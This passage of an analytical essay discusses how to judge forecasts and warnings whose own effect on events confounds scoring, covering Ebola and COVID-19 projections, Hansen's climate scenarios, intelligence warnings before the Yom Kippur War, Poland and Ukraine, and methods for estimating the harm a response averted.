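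They also wrote that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as promised aid arrived, and that the epidemic would end if about 70% of patients received care in conditions that limited transmission. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) stated the condition at the start of the sentence that gave the totals. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) left the condition out of its headline, "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January", but explained it in the article.

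*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives the final count as 28,610 cases. It is fairest to compare this with the projection of 550,000, since both are counts of reported cases. That projection was about 19 times too high, while the more famous number was 49 times too high. The true ratio is somewhat larger than 19, because the final count also includes Guinea, which the projection left out.

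The response can't explain all of this. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the original projections for 27 December with the cases reported by that date:

| Country | Projected without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

If a no-action projection is wrong after people have acted, it should usually be too high. In Sierra Leone, the projection of reported cases was too low. Better reporting may explain this, because the CDC cut its correction for missed cases there from 2.5 to 2.0. Multiplying the projected and actual reported cases by their respective corrections gives about 19,000 true cases for each. Even so, the epidemic had grown as large as in a scenario that assumed no further response. Either the response had achieved little in Sierra Leone by December, or the original projection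 was too low.

Chowell and colleagues blame the overestimates on the assumption of sustained exponential growth, in which cases keep doubling at a fixed interval. District-level data, which became public only in November 2014, showed local outbreaks slowing after a few rounds of infection. The best evidence comes from Gueckedou in Guinea, where the epidemic probably began. Growth there was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Ebola spreads through close contact, and more than 70% of infections may have occurred within families and extended families, so there were soon few new people left to infect around each case.

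A simple equation shows how much this matters. Let C be the total number of cases so far, and let it grow at the rate

dC/dt = rC^p

where r sets the speed. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, the total keeps rising but takes longer and longer to double. Start with the 2,914 cases that the two countries had reported by 31 August, and choose r so that cases are at first growing fast enough to double in 20 days. By 20 January, exponential growth gives about 400,000 cases. Setting p to 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, gives about 35,000.

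At the end of the first two weeks, however, the two curves differ by only about 5%. Meltzer and colleagues checked their model against roughly two weeks of new data and found it accurate to within 9%, but such a short check could not show whether growth would stay exponential. They warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months.

It is still unclear how much of the overestimate was a modelling error. The model left out the disease's clustering within families, while the scenario openly assumed that behaviour would not change. Clustering and behaviour change both contributed to the slow local growth, and Chowell and colleagues say that their relative importance is hard to measure.

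It is harder to attribute a projection's failure to people's response when the projection already included a response, as some Ebola projections did. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* forecast that the epidemic would show no sign of peaking by the end of 2014, and found that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to stop it. Cases peaked in about the fortieth week of the year. The comparison isn't perfect, because responders also took measures that the study had not modelled, such as building treatment units. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling studies, and Chowell and colleagues cite their review as showing that most models overestimated the epidemic's peak and final size.

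Chowell and colleagues also think the dire early estimates probably catalyzed the international response. This is plausible for the estimates as a group, but CDC's published report can't have prompted the whole response, because it mentions aid commitments that governments had already announced.

### Splitting the error in two

The cleanest way to judge a scenario afterwards is to rerun the same model with what people actually did. Write f(a) for the model's projection under the assumed conditions, f(a*) for its projection under the conditions that occurred, and y for the outcome. Then:

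y − f(a) = [f(a*) − f(a)] + [y − f(a*)]

The first bracket is the error from wrong assumptions about the world, and the second is the error from a wrong model. Suppose a model projects 100 deaths with no action, and 30 when rerun with the real response. If 20 people die, the original projection was 80 too high. Wrong assumptions account for 70 of that, and the wrong model accounts for 10.

Such reruns require the old model and good data on what people did. Two studies found ways to manage without them.

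#### Scoring only the weeks when the assumptions held

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined the work of several modelling teams. In each of 14 public rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, the teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios. In most rounds, the four scenarios combined high and low values for two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread.

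Howerton and colleagues, who include many of the modellers, scored only what they call plausible scenario-weeks. They discarded the rest of a round once an unforeseen variant became dominant, which happened after 22 weeks on average. From the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios closest to the real vaccination figures and variants, which left 31% of all scenario-weeks.

In those weeks, the hub's 95% intervals contained the true number of cases only about 79% of the time, so they missed roughly four times as often as they should have. Bad assumptions can't explain most of this, since the method had removed the worst of them. For example, the scenarios had covered the right range for how easily the Delta variant spread, but the projections still missed the timing and size of its summer 2021 wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster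 than expected.

The hub also seems to have been right for the wrong reasons at times. If its models were sound, the projections with the most realistic assumptions should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons.

Howerton and colleagues raise the objection that picking the best scenarios afterwards gives scenario models an unfair advantage over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. They also found no adequate data on how far people complied with distancing measures, so they could not check the scenarios' assumptions about compliance. This is a more serious problem for judging warnings, because how people behave is the most important assumption in a no-action scenario. The method also has almost nothing to score when people respond quickly. Britain locked down a week after Report 9 appeared, and people had begun keeping their distance before that. Treated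 as a conditional forecast, the 510,000 figure cannot be scored, because its condition did not hold.

#### Rescoring old climate projections

Climate scientists have an advantage here, because they can estimate the main quantity that their scenarios have to assume. This is the forcing, a change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. When they compared projected with observed temperatures, 10 of the 17 were consistent with what happened. They then compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

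implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in human-caused forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observation.

The adjustment turned five projections from failures into successes, but it also counted against one from 1970, which had got the temperature right by combining too sensitive a climate with too little forcing. The average skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment.

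The best-known case is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Hansen presented it to the US Congress. It had three scenarios for future emissions, and Hansen's team called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. By 2017, Scenario B had overestimated the warming since publication by about 54%, and its forcing had grown 27% faster than the real one. If warming is proportional to forcing, the overshoot splits as follows:

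- Projected warming divided by observed warming: 1.54
- Projected forcing divided by estimated real forcing: 1.27
- Excess warming per unit of forcing: 1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

Too much forcing therefore explains about half of the overshoot by Hausfather and colleagues' numbers, though they write that differences in forcing "largely" drove it. The model also warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. Part of this excess arises because the model gave air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea. Correcting for that would lower the model's trend by about 7% and leave an excess of roughly 13%, which is small enough for the projection to count as consistent with observation.

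Some defenders of the projection point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat. Hausfather and colleagues blame the excess forcing mainly on methane and on halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, without separating the two. The limits on CFCs can therefore explain only part of the excess forcing, which itself explains about half of the overshoot. Nor is this a case of a warning defeating itself. Governments signed the treaty the year before Hansen's projection appeared, and they did so to protect the ozone layer. (Simulations of a world without the treaty address how much harm it averted.)

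Not everyone accepts the adjustment. Commenting on Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions. But he said the forecasts still "ran hot", since temperatures rose less than in either of the two scenarios he considered realistic. Another commenter replied that both the warming and the forcing had fallen between Scenario B and the low-emissions Scenario C. Both have a point. Someone who planned around Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for too much warming, whatever the cause of the error, but deciding whether to trust the physics requires the adjusted comparison.

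Schmidt, a co-author of the study who works at the institute that produced Hansen's model, cautions that different kinds of forcing may not warm the planet equally and that the real forcing is uncertain, mostly because of aerosols, fine particles that can cool the planet. The correction also works badly for Scenario C, where forcing stopped rising after 2000. A projection counts as consistent if the 95% interval for its difference from observation includes zero, so greater uncertainty widens the interval and can let a projection with a large error pass. The "14 out of 17" result is good evidence that the models had the physics roughly right, but it doesn't show that they were precise.

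### Telling a misread scenario from a bad model

A critic or defender of a projection can work through these steps:

1. Find the full condition. Check whether it excluded only government action or also what people would do on their own.
2. Look for any place or period where the condition roughly held, and score the projection there as an ordinary forecast. The early outbreak in Gueckedou is useful for this reason.
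3. Elsewhere, rerun the model with the real response, or use the published scenario closest to it. If the result matches events, critics have probably misread a scenario. If it misses badly, the model was wrong, and the response is no excuse.
4. If neither check is possible, leave the verdict open. Even a good match in step 3 doesn't prove that the no-action figure was right, because the model could still be wrong about a world that nobody saw.
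5. Judge the presentation separately. If the modellers thought the condition was unlikely, they should have said so next to the number, and given a figure for a future they did expect.

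## Why are security warnings that worked often remembered as mistakes?

An enemy, unlike a virus, can react to a forecast. If analysts warn of an attack and their government calls up its reserves, the enemy may realise that it has lost the chance of surprise and call off the attack. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and the enemy is unlikely to correct the record because few leaders want to admit that they backed down.

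When a country mobilises in response to a warning and the enemy then cancels its attack, the warning can look like a mistake. This is the warning paradox. (The Cipher Brief uses the same name for a different problem, correct warnings that governments fail to match with policy.) In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), Handel argued that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise, and he summed up his pessimism in five paradoxes of intelligence. In his work on surprise attack, he called the cancelled attack a self-negating prophecy. He thought it was extremely hard, even in retrospect, to know whether the mobilisation was justified.

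Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of the American failure to foresee Japan's attack in December 1941, describes how earlier alerts that led to nothing had dulled people's reactions to new ones by the time the real attack was approaching. In June 1940, for example, Washington ordered the army in Hawaii to prepare for a raid from across the Pacific, and none came.

Richard Betts explained in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) why no reform can remove the problem. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and the false alarms make people less sensitive again.

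Many of those alarms may still be worth acting on. Suppose being caught unprepared would do 50 times as much harm as mobilising, and mobilising would prevent all of that harm. Mobilising is then worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A government that mobilised every time the chance was 3% would see no attack about 97 times in 100, even if mobilising never deterred anybody. The absence of an attack can therefore also mean that the government took a sensible precaution against an unlikely one.

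Handel recommended this kind of insurance. He wrote that when in doubt, it is always safer to mobilise, even at very high cost, particularly for a vulnerable country such as Israel. He also wrote that frequent mobilisation must not be allowed to lower alertness, and that analysts need detailed criteria, such as the movements of foreign advisers or simultaneous mobilisation in several enemy countries, for telling real alarms from false ones. This is difficult in practice, and Grabo lists the "cry-wolf syndrome" among the standard hazards of the job in *Warning Intelligence*.

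### Israel's Blue-White alert

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted it back. In November 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, passed on reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told ministers and generals that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because he thought Sadat was capable of acting illogically. Within weeks, news came that Sadat had put the plan aside for the moment.

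A second scare followed in the spring. On 24 April 1973, according to the released minutes reported by The Jerusalem Post, Zeira told the cabinet about warnings that Egypt and Syria might go to war within the next month. He did not believe them. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) reports his argument that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May because it knew it was militarily weaker.

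Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, prepared for war anyway, in an alert called Blue-White. Elazar also hoped to deter an attack. On 19 April he had asked the commander of the air force which precautions would do that, according to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020). The alert lasted until August, and no attack came. An often-repeated estimate of the alert's cost is about $10 million, and some estimates are higher.

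One explanation for why Egypt did not attack in May 1973 is that Israel's Blue-White alert deterred it. The evidence is mainly the timing, since the Egyptian army stood down after Israel prepared. Sadat gave another explanation in his memoirs, where he wrote that he never intended to fight in May and had staged the preparations to mislead Israel. But he wrote this after the war, when he had good reason to present himself as a master of deception.

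The third explanation is that Sadat did mean to attack in May but postponed it because his ally, President Hafez Assad of Syria, asked him to. The Soviet Union had promised Assad tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, and his army needed a few months to absorb them. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) presents this as fact but cites no document. Mohamed el-Gamasy, the Egyptian army's head of operations, gives this account some support. He recalled listing suitable periods for an attack in 1973, including May, but the list was not an order to attack.

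Neither the second explanation nor the third involves Israel's preparations. The warning was wrong if Sadat was bluffing. If he was waiting for Assad, it was right about his intentions, but a Soviet delivery schedule held off the attack. The best-known example of the warning paradox may therefore not be an example of it. The deterrence explanation looks the weakest of the three, though nobody can rule it out while most of Egypt's records from the period remain closed. The Israeli minutes are now open, but they can only show what Israelis believed about Sadat.

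### From May to October

Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm. According to QOSHE, neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses after that.

Zeira's reputation rested on weak evidence. His theory was that Egypt would not start a war it could not win, and would therefore wait until it could strike deep inside Israel. Suppose a minister at first gave this theory a 50% chance of being right. If it was right, every scare would end quietly. If it was wrong, suppose each scare still had a 70% chance of ending quietly, because Sadat might be deterred, delayed or bluffing. The quiet in May should then have raised the minister's confidence only from 50% to 59%.

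But May was not the first such episode. Elazar believed that Egypt had also held back at the end of 1971, for fear of failure. On the same assumptions, three scares in a row without an attack would raise confidence in the theory to 74%. That confidence would be reasonable, but it would still leave about a one in four chance that the theory is wrong, which is far too high for a country that depends on calling up its reserves in time.

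The theory was out of date, because during 1972 Sadat had decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had, to seize some ground in Sinai and force negotiations.

Blue-White does not explain everything that followed. Zeira had given the same low estimate in December 1972, and his colleagues had other reasons for confidence. In a speech on 17 July 1973, Dayan emphasized the improving relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which wanted a war in the Middle East. Shalom concludes that the belief that war was unlikely rested on much more than the military balance. He also found a more cautious view in the records. At a General Staff meeting on 16 April, someone, most likely Zeira, said that Egypt would fight if it decided to, even if the Russians said no. Eight days later, though, Zeira's survey for the cabinet gave the impression that Egypt could not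 ignore Soviet wishes.

In late September Egypt announced a military exercise along the canal, and convoys began arriving every night. King Hussein of Jordan came in person to warn the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Israel had already received 11 warnings from foreign intelligence sources that month. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert, although Zeira still thought war extremely unlikely, but the reserves were still at home. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits Elazar with a clear approach to managing risk but judges that the alert was far from sufficient. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

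Copple concludes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that governments should not plan on receiving a warning that leaves no room for doubt. The better forecasts of 1973 left room for doubt. In May, Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst at the US State Department, put the chance of an Israeli-Egyptian war within six months at better than 50-50 unless there was a credible American peace initiative, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*. War came in the fifth month. Anyone who judged the spring's warnings by whether war came in May would have dismissed Merrick's too, even though his forecast had five months left to run.

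### Poland, December 1980

More is known about why the Soviet Union did not invade Poland in 1980, because several former communist countries have opened their records. Strikes that summer had produced Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members, and Soviet leaders feared that Poland's communist government would lose control. On 2 December the director of the CIA told President Jimmy Carter that he believed Soviet forces were preparing to intervene. The next day Carter privately warned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. On 7 December the White House announced that preparations for a possible invasion appeared to be complete.

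The records show that the preparations were real. In late August a group of senior Soviet leaders had asked for permission to bring four divisions to combat readiness in case Poland needed "military assistance". East German and Czechoslovak files describe plans for troops from both countries to enter Poland alongside Soviet ones, under cover of an exercise. Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, a CIA source on the Polish general staff, reported the plan at the time.

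What the Soviet leaders meant to do with these forces is less clear. Some historians think they mainly wanted to frighten the Poles. Mark Kramer, who has translated and published many of the Soviet documents, thinks the troops were meant to support a crackdown by the Polish authorities, and that Moscow postponed the operation when the Poles asked for more time.

The dates help show which American warnings could have had an effect. The leaders of the Soviet bloc met in Moscow on 5 December. The Polish party leader, Stanisław Kania, recalled telling Brezhnev that an invasion would set off a national uprising, and said Brezhnev replied that Soviet troops would not go in without him. If that conversation settled the matter, the White House announcement came two days too late to affect it. Carter's private message, sent two days before the conversation, could have had some influence, but Kania's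 objections are the better documented cause.

The best evidence that Western reactions mattered at all comes from the minutes of a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, a year after the warnings. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, opposed sending troops even if Solidarity took power, and mentioned the burden of Western sanctions as one reason. The minutes show that Soviet leaders were considering sanctions by then, but not that they would have invaded in 1980 if Carter had kept quiet.

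Records can show whether the opponent had a plan, and sometimes who argued for dropping it. To credit the warning, a historian needs more specific evidence, such as minutes in which leaders discuss the other side's response and change their decision because of it. Such minutes may not exist, since people do not always write down their reasons or give the real ones.

### Ukraine, 2022

In late 2021 and early 2022, American officials warned publicly that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They released intelligence unusually quickly, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. Many people doubted them, partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. News reports named 16 February as a likely date for the attack. Russian officials mocked the warnings when that day passed without an attack, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

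For eight days, the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine looked like a false alarm. If President Vladimir Putin had called off the invasion during that time, many people would still remember them that way, even though the intelligence would have been just as good. The warnings are remembered as accurate because they did not prevent the war. The United States had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine, and the threat of sanctions was not enough to stop Putin.

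A good intelligence service looks less accurate than it is because its warnings help stop the plans they describe. Suppose a service issues ten warnings about real plans and the response stops six of them. Only four plans will be carried out, so the service will seem to have been wrong more often than right. If its government had ignored the warnings, all ten would have come true.

Some of the smaller warnings about Ukraine remain unconfirmed. On 3 February American officials said that Russia was planning to film a faked Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading, but no such film appeared. Exposing the plan may have made it useless, or the intelligence may have been wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without access to Russian files. The battle for Kyiv did take place, however, so we can tell that the expectation that the city might fall within days was mistaken.

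### Were most of the alarms simply exaggerated?

The political scientist John Mueller has argued for decades that these warnings were mistakes. In *The Stupidity of War* (2021), he makes a case for complacency, arguing that American officials and experts have inflated one threat after another since 1945. In a 1988 article on "the essential irrelevance of nuclear weapons", he held that Soviet leaders did not want to start another world war, so nuclear weapons were not needed to stop them. If he is right, the long peace in Europe does not show that people were right to warn of a Soviet attack and arm against it, because there was no attack to deter.

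The evidence supports Mueller on some important points. Historians who have searched the Warsaw Pact's files found plans for deep offensives into Western Europe, but the plans generally assumed that NATO had attacked first. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles of the chemical and biological weapons that the American government had warned about. That warning was false, and acting on it was extremely expensive. Mueller is most persuasive in cases like these, where the response did more harm than the threat could have.

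The three cases above fit his view less well. Ukraine contradicts it outright. In Poland the preparations were real, though he could fairly say that Soviet leaders' reluctance did more to prevent an invasion than any American warning. The Israeli case is the most awkward for him, because Zeira reasoned much as he does. Zeira thought war would be irrational for Egypt, and he had seen earlier alarms come to nothing. This reasoning held up in December 1972 and May 1973 but failed in October 1973, and the harm from that error far outweighed the benefit of the two correct calls.

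Mueller claims only that most alarms were exaggerated, so a few counterexamples cannot refute him. But his examples are mostly alarms that people already regard as failures, and any alarm that helped prevent the threat it warned about would be among them. To find out what share of alarms were baseless, someone would have to sample alarms without regard to how they turned out, then look for evidence of the opponent's plans in each case. Nobody seems to have done this, so it is hard to say more than that such a sample would probably contain many exaggerations.

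Mueller's September 2026 essay extends the argument to AI. A long run of exaggerated warnings is a fair reason to start out sceptical of the next one, but it is little evidence about whether a particular danger is real. The comparison with war is also imperfect, because the alarms in his list mostly concerned what foreign leaders might decide to do, and he gives their apparent good sense as a large part of the reason the disasters did not happen. A warning that an AI system will behave in ways its developers did not intend does not depend on anybody deciding to start a catastrophe. But investigators can test AI systems directly, instead of waiting decades for an enemy's archives to open.

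### How accurate are intelligence analysts?

Most of the famous cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how accurate analysts usually are. For a broader sample, David Mandel and Alan Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, mostly about the Middle East and Africa, and compared the probabilities with what happened in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014).

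The analysts were good at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that occurred than to those that did not. Senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. The analysts were also well calibrated, and when their calibration was off, they were usually underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. This underconfidence was greater for hard questions and for the forecasts that mattered most to policy, perhaps because analysts expect more blame for a confident mistake than for a cautious one.

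This kind of scoring does not account for self-defeating warnings, so such warnings should make analysts look overconfident about likely dangers, because some of the events they call likely would be prevented. Mandel and Barnes found the opposite, which suggests that self-defeating warnings were too rare to distort the overall result. They would be expected to be rare in Canadian reports about distant countries, whose affairs Canada can seldom change. The result may not apply to Israeli analysts warning about Egypt, or to American analysts, whose president can quickly threaten sanctions.

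Researchers also disagree about how analysts compare with other forecasters. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market open to intelligence staff, and found the market more accurate. The reports often used words where the market used numbers, so readers had to estimate what probability each report implied. Mandel replied in 2019 that this made the comparison inconclusive, because some of the measured error could have come from the readers' estimates. Most of the warnings in this history have the same problem. For example, nobody can calculate a Brier score for Zeira's "very small" and "close to zero" without first deciding what numbers he meant.

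## How can the harm a response averted be estimated?

The harm a response averted is Y₀ − Y₁, where Y₀ is the harm without the response and Y₁ the harm with it. In an epidemic, researchers can count only Y₁ and have to estimate Y₀, and the result can depend heavily on that estimate. In the best-known calculation from the COVID-19 pandemic, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) found in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* that public health measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries by 4 May 2020. Those countries had reported 128,928 deaths, so averted deaths make up about 96% of the estimated Y₀. If the true Y₀ was half as large, the measures averted about 1.5 million deaths.

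Every method replaces Y₀ with something that researchers can observe or calculate, and each needs an assumption about how good the replacement is.

### Comparing one place with another

The simplest method is to compare a place that responded with one that did not. This assumes that the two would have suffered equally if neither had acted, which is rarely true. Sweden, which had no lockdown in spring 2020, shows how much the result depends on the places compared. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) point out in a commentary that it had fewer deaths per head than Belgium, Italy, Spain or the United Kingdom, which makes lockdowns look useless. It also had several times as many deaths per head as Denmark, Norway and Finland, which makes them look very effective.

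Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose half the towns in a region respond to a warning about a disease and the other half do not.

| | Cases before | Cases after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns that responded | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Towns that did not | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Cases fell by 40 in the group with the response and by 10 in the group without it, so the estimate is 40 − 10 = 30 cases averted. This assumes that without the response, cases in the first group would also have fallen by 10.

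It also assumes that the response had no effect on the second group. Suppose instead that the second group avoided 20 cases because fewer infected people visited from the towns that responded. Without the response, it would have had 110 cases, a rise of 10. The first group would presumably have risen to 110 as well, so the response averted 110 − 60 = 50 cases there. The total for both groups is 70, more than twice the estimate. The Y2K repairs raise the same problem, because organizations that started late used patches that others had paid for.

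Spillover can also work in the other direction. Suppose the incidents are burglaries, and each group would have had 70 if the first had not installed better locks. The locks drive some burglars to the second group, so burglaries fall to 60 in the first and rise to 90 in the second. The estimate is still that the locks prevented 30 burglaries, although they increased the total by 10.

COVID-19 made both assumptions hard to meet. Governments tightened rules when case numbers were rising, as *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* notes, so the places that acted were often already on a different trend from those that waited. Untreated places were also scarce. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, explain that so many countries acted at nearly the same time in the first wave that the effects are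 difficult to isolate. Still, having no comparison group is probably worse. When *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tried three methods on American data, the methods without a comparison group tended to estimate larger effects, because they attributed to the rules changes that people were making anyway.

### A stand-in for a Sweden that locked down

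When no single place is a good match for the one being studied, researchers can compare it with a weighted average of several, a method called synthetic control. They choose the weights so that the average tracks the studied place until the response begins, and they treat any later gap as the response's effect. This assumes that the two would have kept matching without the response.

Researchers usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing a place that adopted it with a weighted mixture of places that did not. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) did the reverse, because Sweden had not locked down. They compared it with a mixture of countries that had (30% Denmark, 26% the Netherlands, 25% Finland, 15% Norway and 4% Spain). The mixture matched Sweden's growth in infections over the first 13 days, as well as its population size, age and share of city-dwellers. Sweden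 had 5,806 deaths between mid-March and 1 September 2020, and the mixture had 3,013, or 48% fewer. A second mixture, which was more than half Belgium and matched early deaths instead of infections, had 38% fewer deaths than Sweden.

The direction of this result is better supported than its size. Born and colleagues repeated the exercise with each of the other countries in Sweden's place, and Sweden's gap was by far the largest relative to how well each mixture had matched beforehand. But the estimated reduction in deaths fell to 26%, or about 1,500 lives, when they left out the Netherlands, and rose to 82%, or about 4,700 lives, when they left out Finland.

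Swedes also travelled less and stayed at home more without a lockdown, according to Google's location data. They started before the date of the imaginary lockdown, but changed their behaviour less than people in the mixture did. Born and colleagues think these voluntary changes may be why the lockdown effect took three or four weeks to appear. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022), in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, disagree. They used eight indicators, found sizable effects within a week, and attribute the longer delay mainly to how little Sweden was testing.

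In *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden*, Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023) argue that recommendations were about as effective in Sweden as strict laws were in comparable countries. They are Swedish officials who were assessing their own policy, and the synthetic-control estimates suggest that strict laws would have been more effective.

Born and colleagues can't rule out that Swedes were more careful because the rest of Europe had locked down. That possibility makes Sweden weaker evidence of how Europe would have fared if no country had locked down, but it doesn't undermine their estimate for Sweden, which takes the neighbours' lockdowns as given.

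### Where the 3.1 million came from

Flaxman and colleagues relied on simulation, which requires the model to be right about a world that nobody saw. They worked in four steps:

1. Take the daily deaths in each country and work backwards to the infections that caused them.
2. Estimate R, the average number of people each case infects, before and after each public health measure.
3. Run the model again with R stuck at its starting value, which averaged 3.8.
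4. Subtract the deaths in the first run from those in the second.

The result implies that the measures prevented about 96% of deaths, compared with 38% or 48% for a hypothetical Swedish lockdown. Much of the gap comes from the baselines. Born and colleagues compared a lockdown with what Swedes actually did, while the 3.1 million estimate assumes a Europe where nobody changed anything. That assumption is extreme, as a rough calculation shows. The study estimated that 12 to 15 million people had been infected, so about one infection in a hundred was fatal. At that rate, 3.2 million deaths by early May would have required roughly 300 million infections among 375 million people.

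Flaxman and colleagues called this baseline "illustrative only" and wrote that R would have fallen even without government action. They also wrote that they had not allowed for extra deaths in overwhelmed hospitals, an error in the opposite direction. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state nevertheless used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

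#### The charge of circular reasoning

The model let R change only on days when a measure began. If people gradually became more careful in early March, the model could only count the effect as that of a measure. It attributed most of the fall in R to lockdown, which it estimated had cut transmission by 81%. Kuhbandner and Homburg call this reasoning circular.

The problem is clear in Sweden, where transmission also fell. In the model, a ban on public events accounted for almost all of that fall, although such bans were ineffective in its estimates for everywhere else. In Lund University's *Three reasons why mathematical models failed to predict the spread*, the researcher Kristian Soltesz calls this pattern "almost too good to be true". He accepts that the measures may well have worked, but says the model could not show how effective they were.

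The same Imperial College team had built another model, in which R followed people's movements. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, ran both models on European data. For the United Kingdom, the first model estimated R at 3.39 on the day before lockdown, while the mobility model estimated it at 1.11 when lockdown began. If the mobility model is right, the epidemic had almost stopped growing before the order took effect. The two models looked about equally close to the daily death counts, though formal measures of fit favoured the mobility model. The published range of 2.8 to 3.5 million deaths averted assumes the first model is correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty over which model to use.

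Chin and colleagues conclude that claims about lockdown were "grossly exaggerated", which goes further than their evidence. Official measures that came before lockdown also reduced movement, so the second model can't separate the effects of orders from those of free choice. The model also estimated that R was well above 1 in Belgium, France and Spain when they locked down, and Chin and colleagues accept that lockdown may have helped in such places.

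*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) reports that when a critic reran the original model for England and let R vary smoothly, infections peaked before lockdown. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started also suggested an earlier peak. The paper explains that deaths rising before a lockdown and falling afterwards are very weak evidence that the lockdown worked, however many countries show the pattern, because governments lock down only while things are getting worse and every wave ends eventually. Even so, it finds that lockdowns probably made waves subside faster.

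Kuhbandner and Homburg make a weaker criticism. They looked for a break in British deaths around 15 April, 23 days after lockdown, and found none. But the delay from infection to death varies widely, so even a sudden drop in infections would show up as a gradual bend in deaths. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* uses a distribution in which about a third of deaths fall outside the period from 15 to 37 days after infection.

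They also argue that R falls by itself as the virus runs out of people to infect, but this can't explain much of the fall by May. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* gives a formula in which R is proportional to S^λ, where S is the share of people not yet infected. The exponent λ is larger when people differ more in how easily they catch and spread the virus, and one estimate for England is 2.9. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 5.1% of people in the United Kingdom had been infected, which makes S about 0.95 and lowers R by about 14%. R had to fall by at least 74% to get from 3.8 to below 1, so changes in behaviour must have caused most of the fall.

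The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people changed because of orders or of their own accord. That matters a great deal for judging lockdowns, but less for judging the warnings. Someone who stayed at home in early March after hearing that hospitals might overflow was responding to a warning, even if no law required it. Crediting voluntary change takes deaths averted away from lockdown without necessarily taking them away from the warning. (Some of the credit belongs to neither, because people were also reacting to the deaths they could see in Italy.)

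#### The cost of a week's delay

A simulation that changes only the date of a response still needs an assumption, though a less drastic one. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* moved England's measures one week earlier and found about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, a 74% reduction in the modelled toll. Moving them another week earlier cut the remaining deaths by another 74%. These percentages mostly follow from the assumed growth rate, under which infections nearly quadrupled each week until the measures began. If people were already slowing the spread before then, earlier measures would have prevented fewer deaths than the model estimated.

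### Testing the Imperial projections on Sweden

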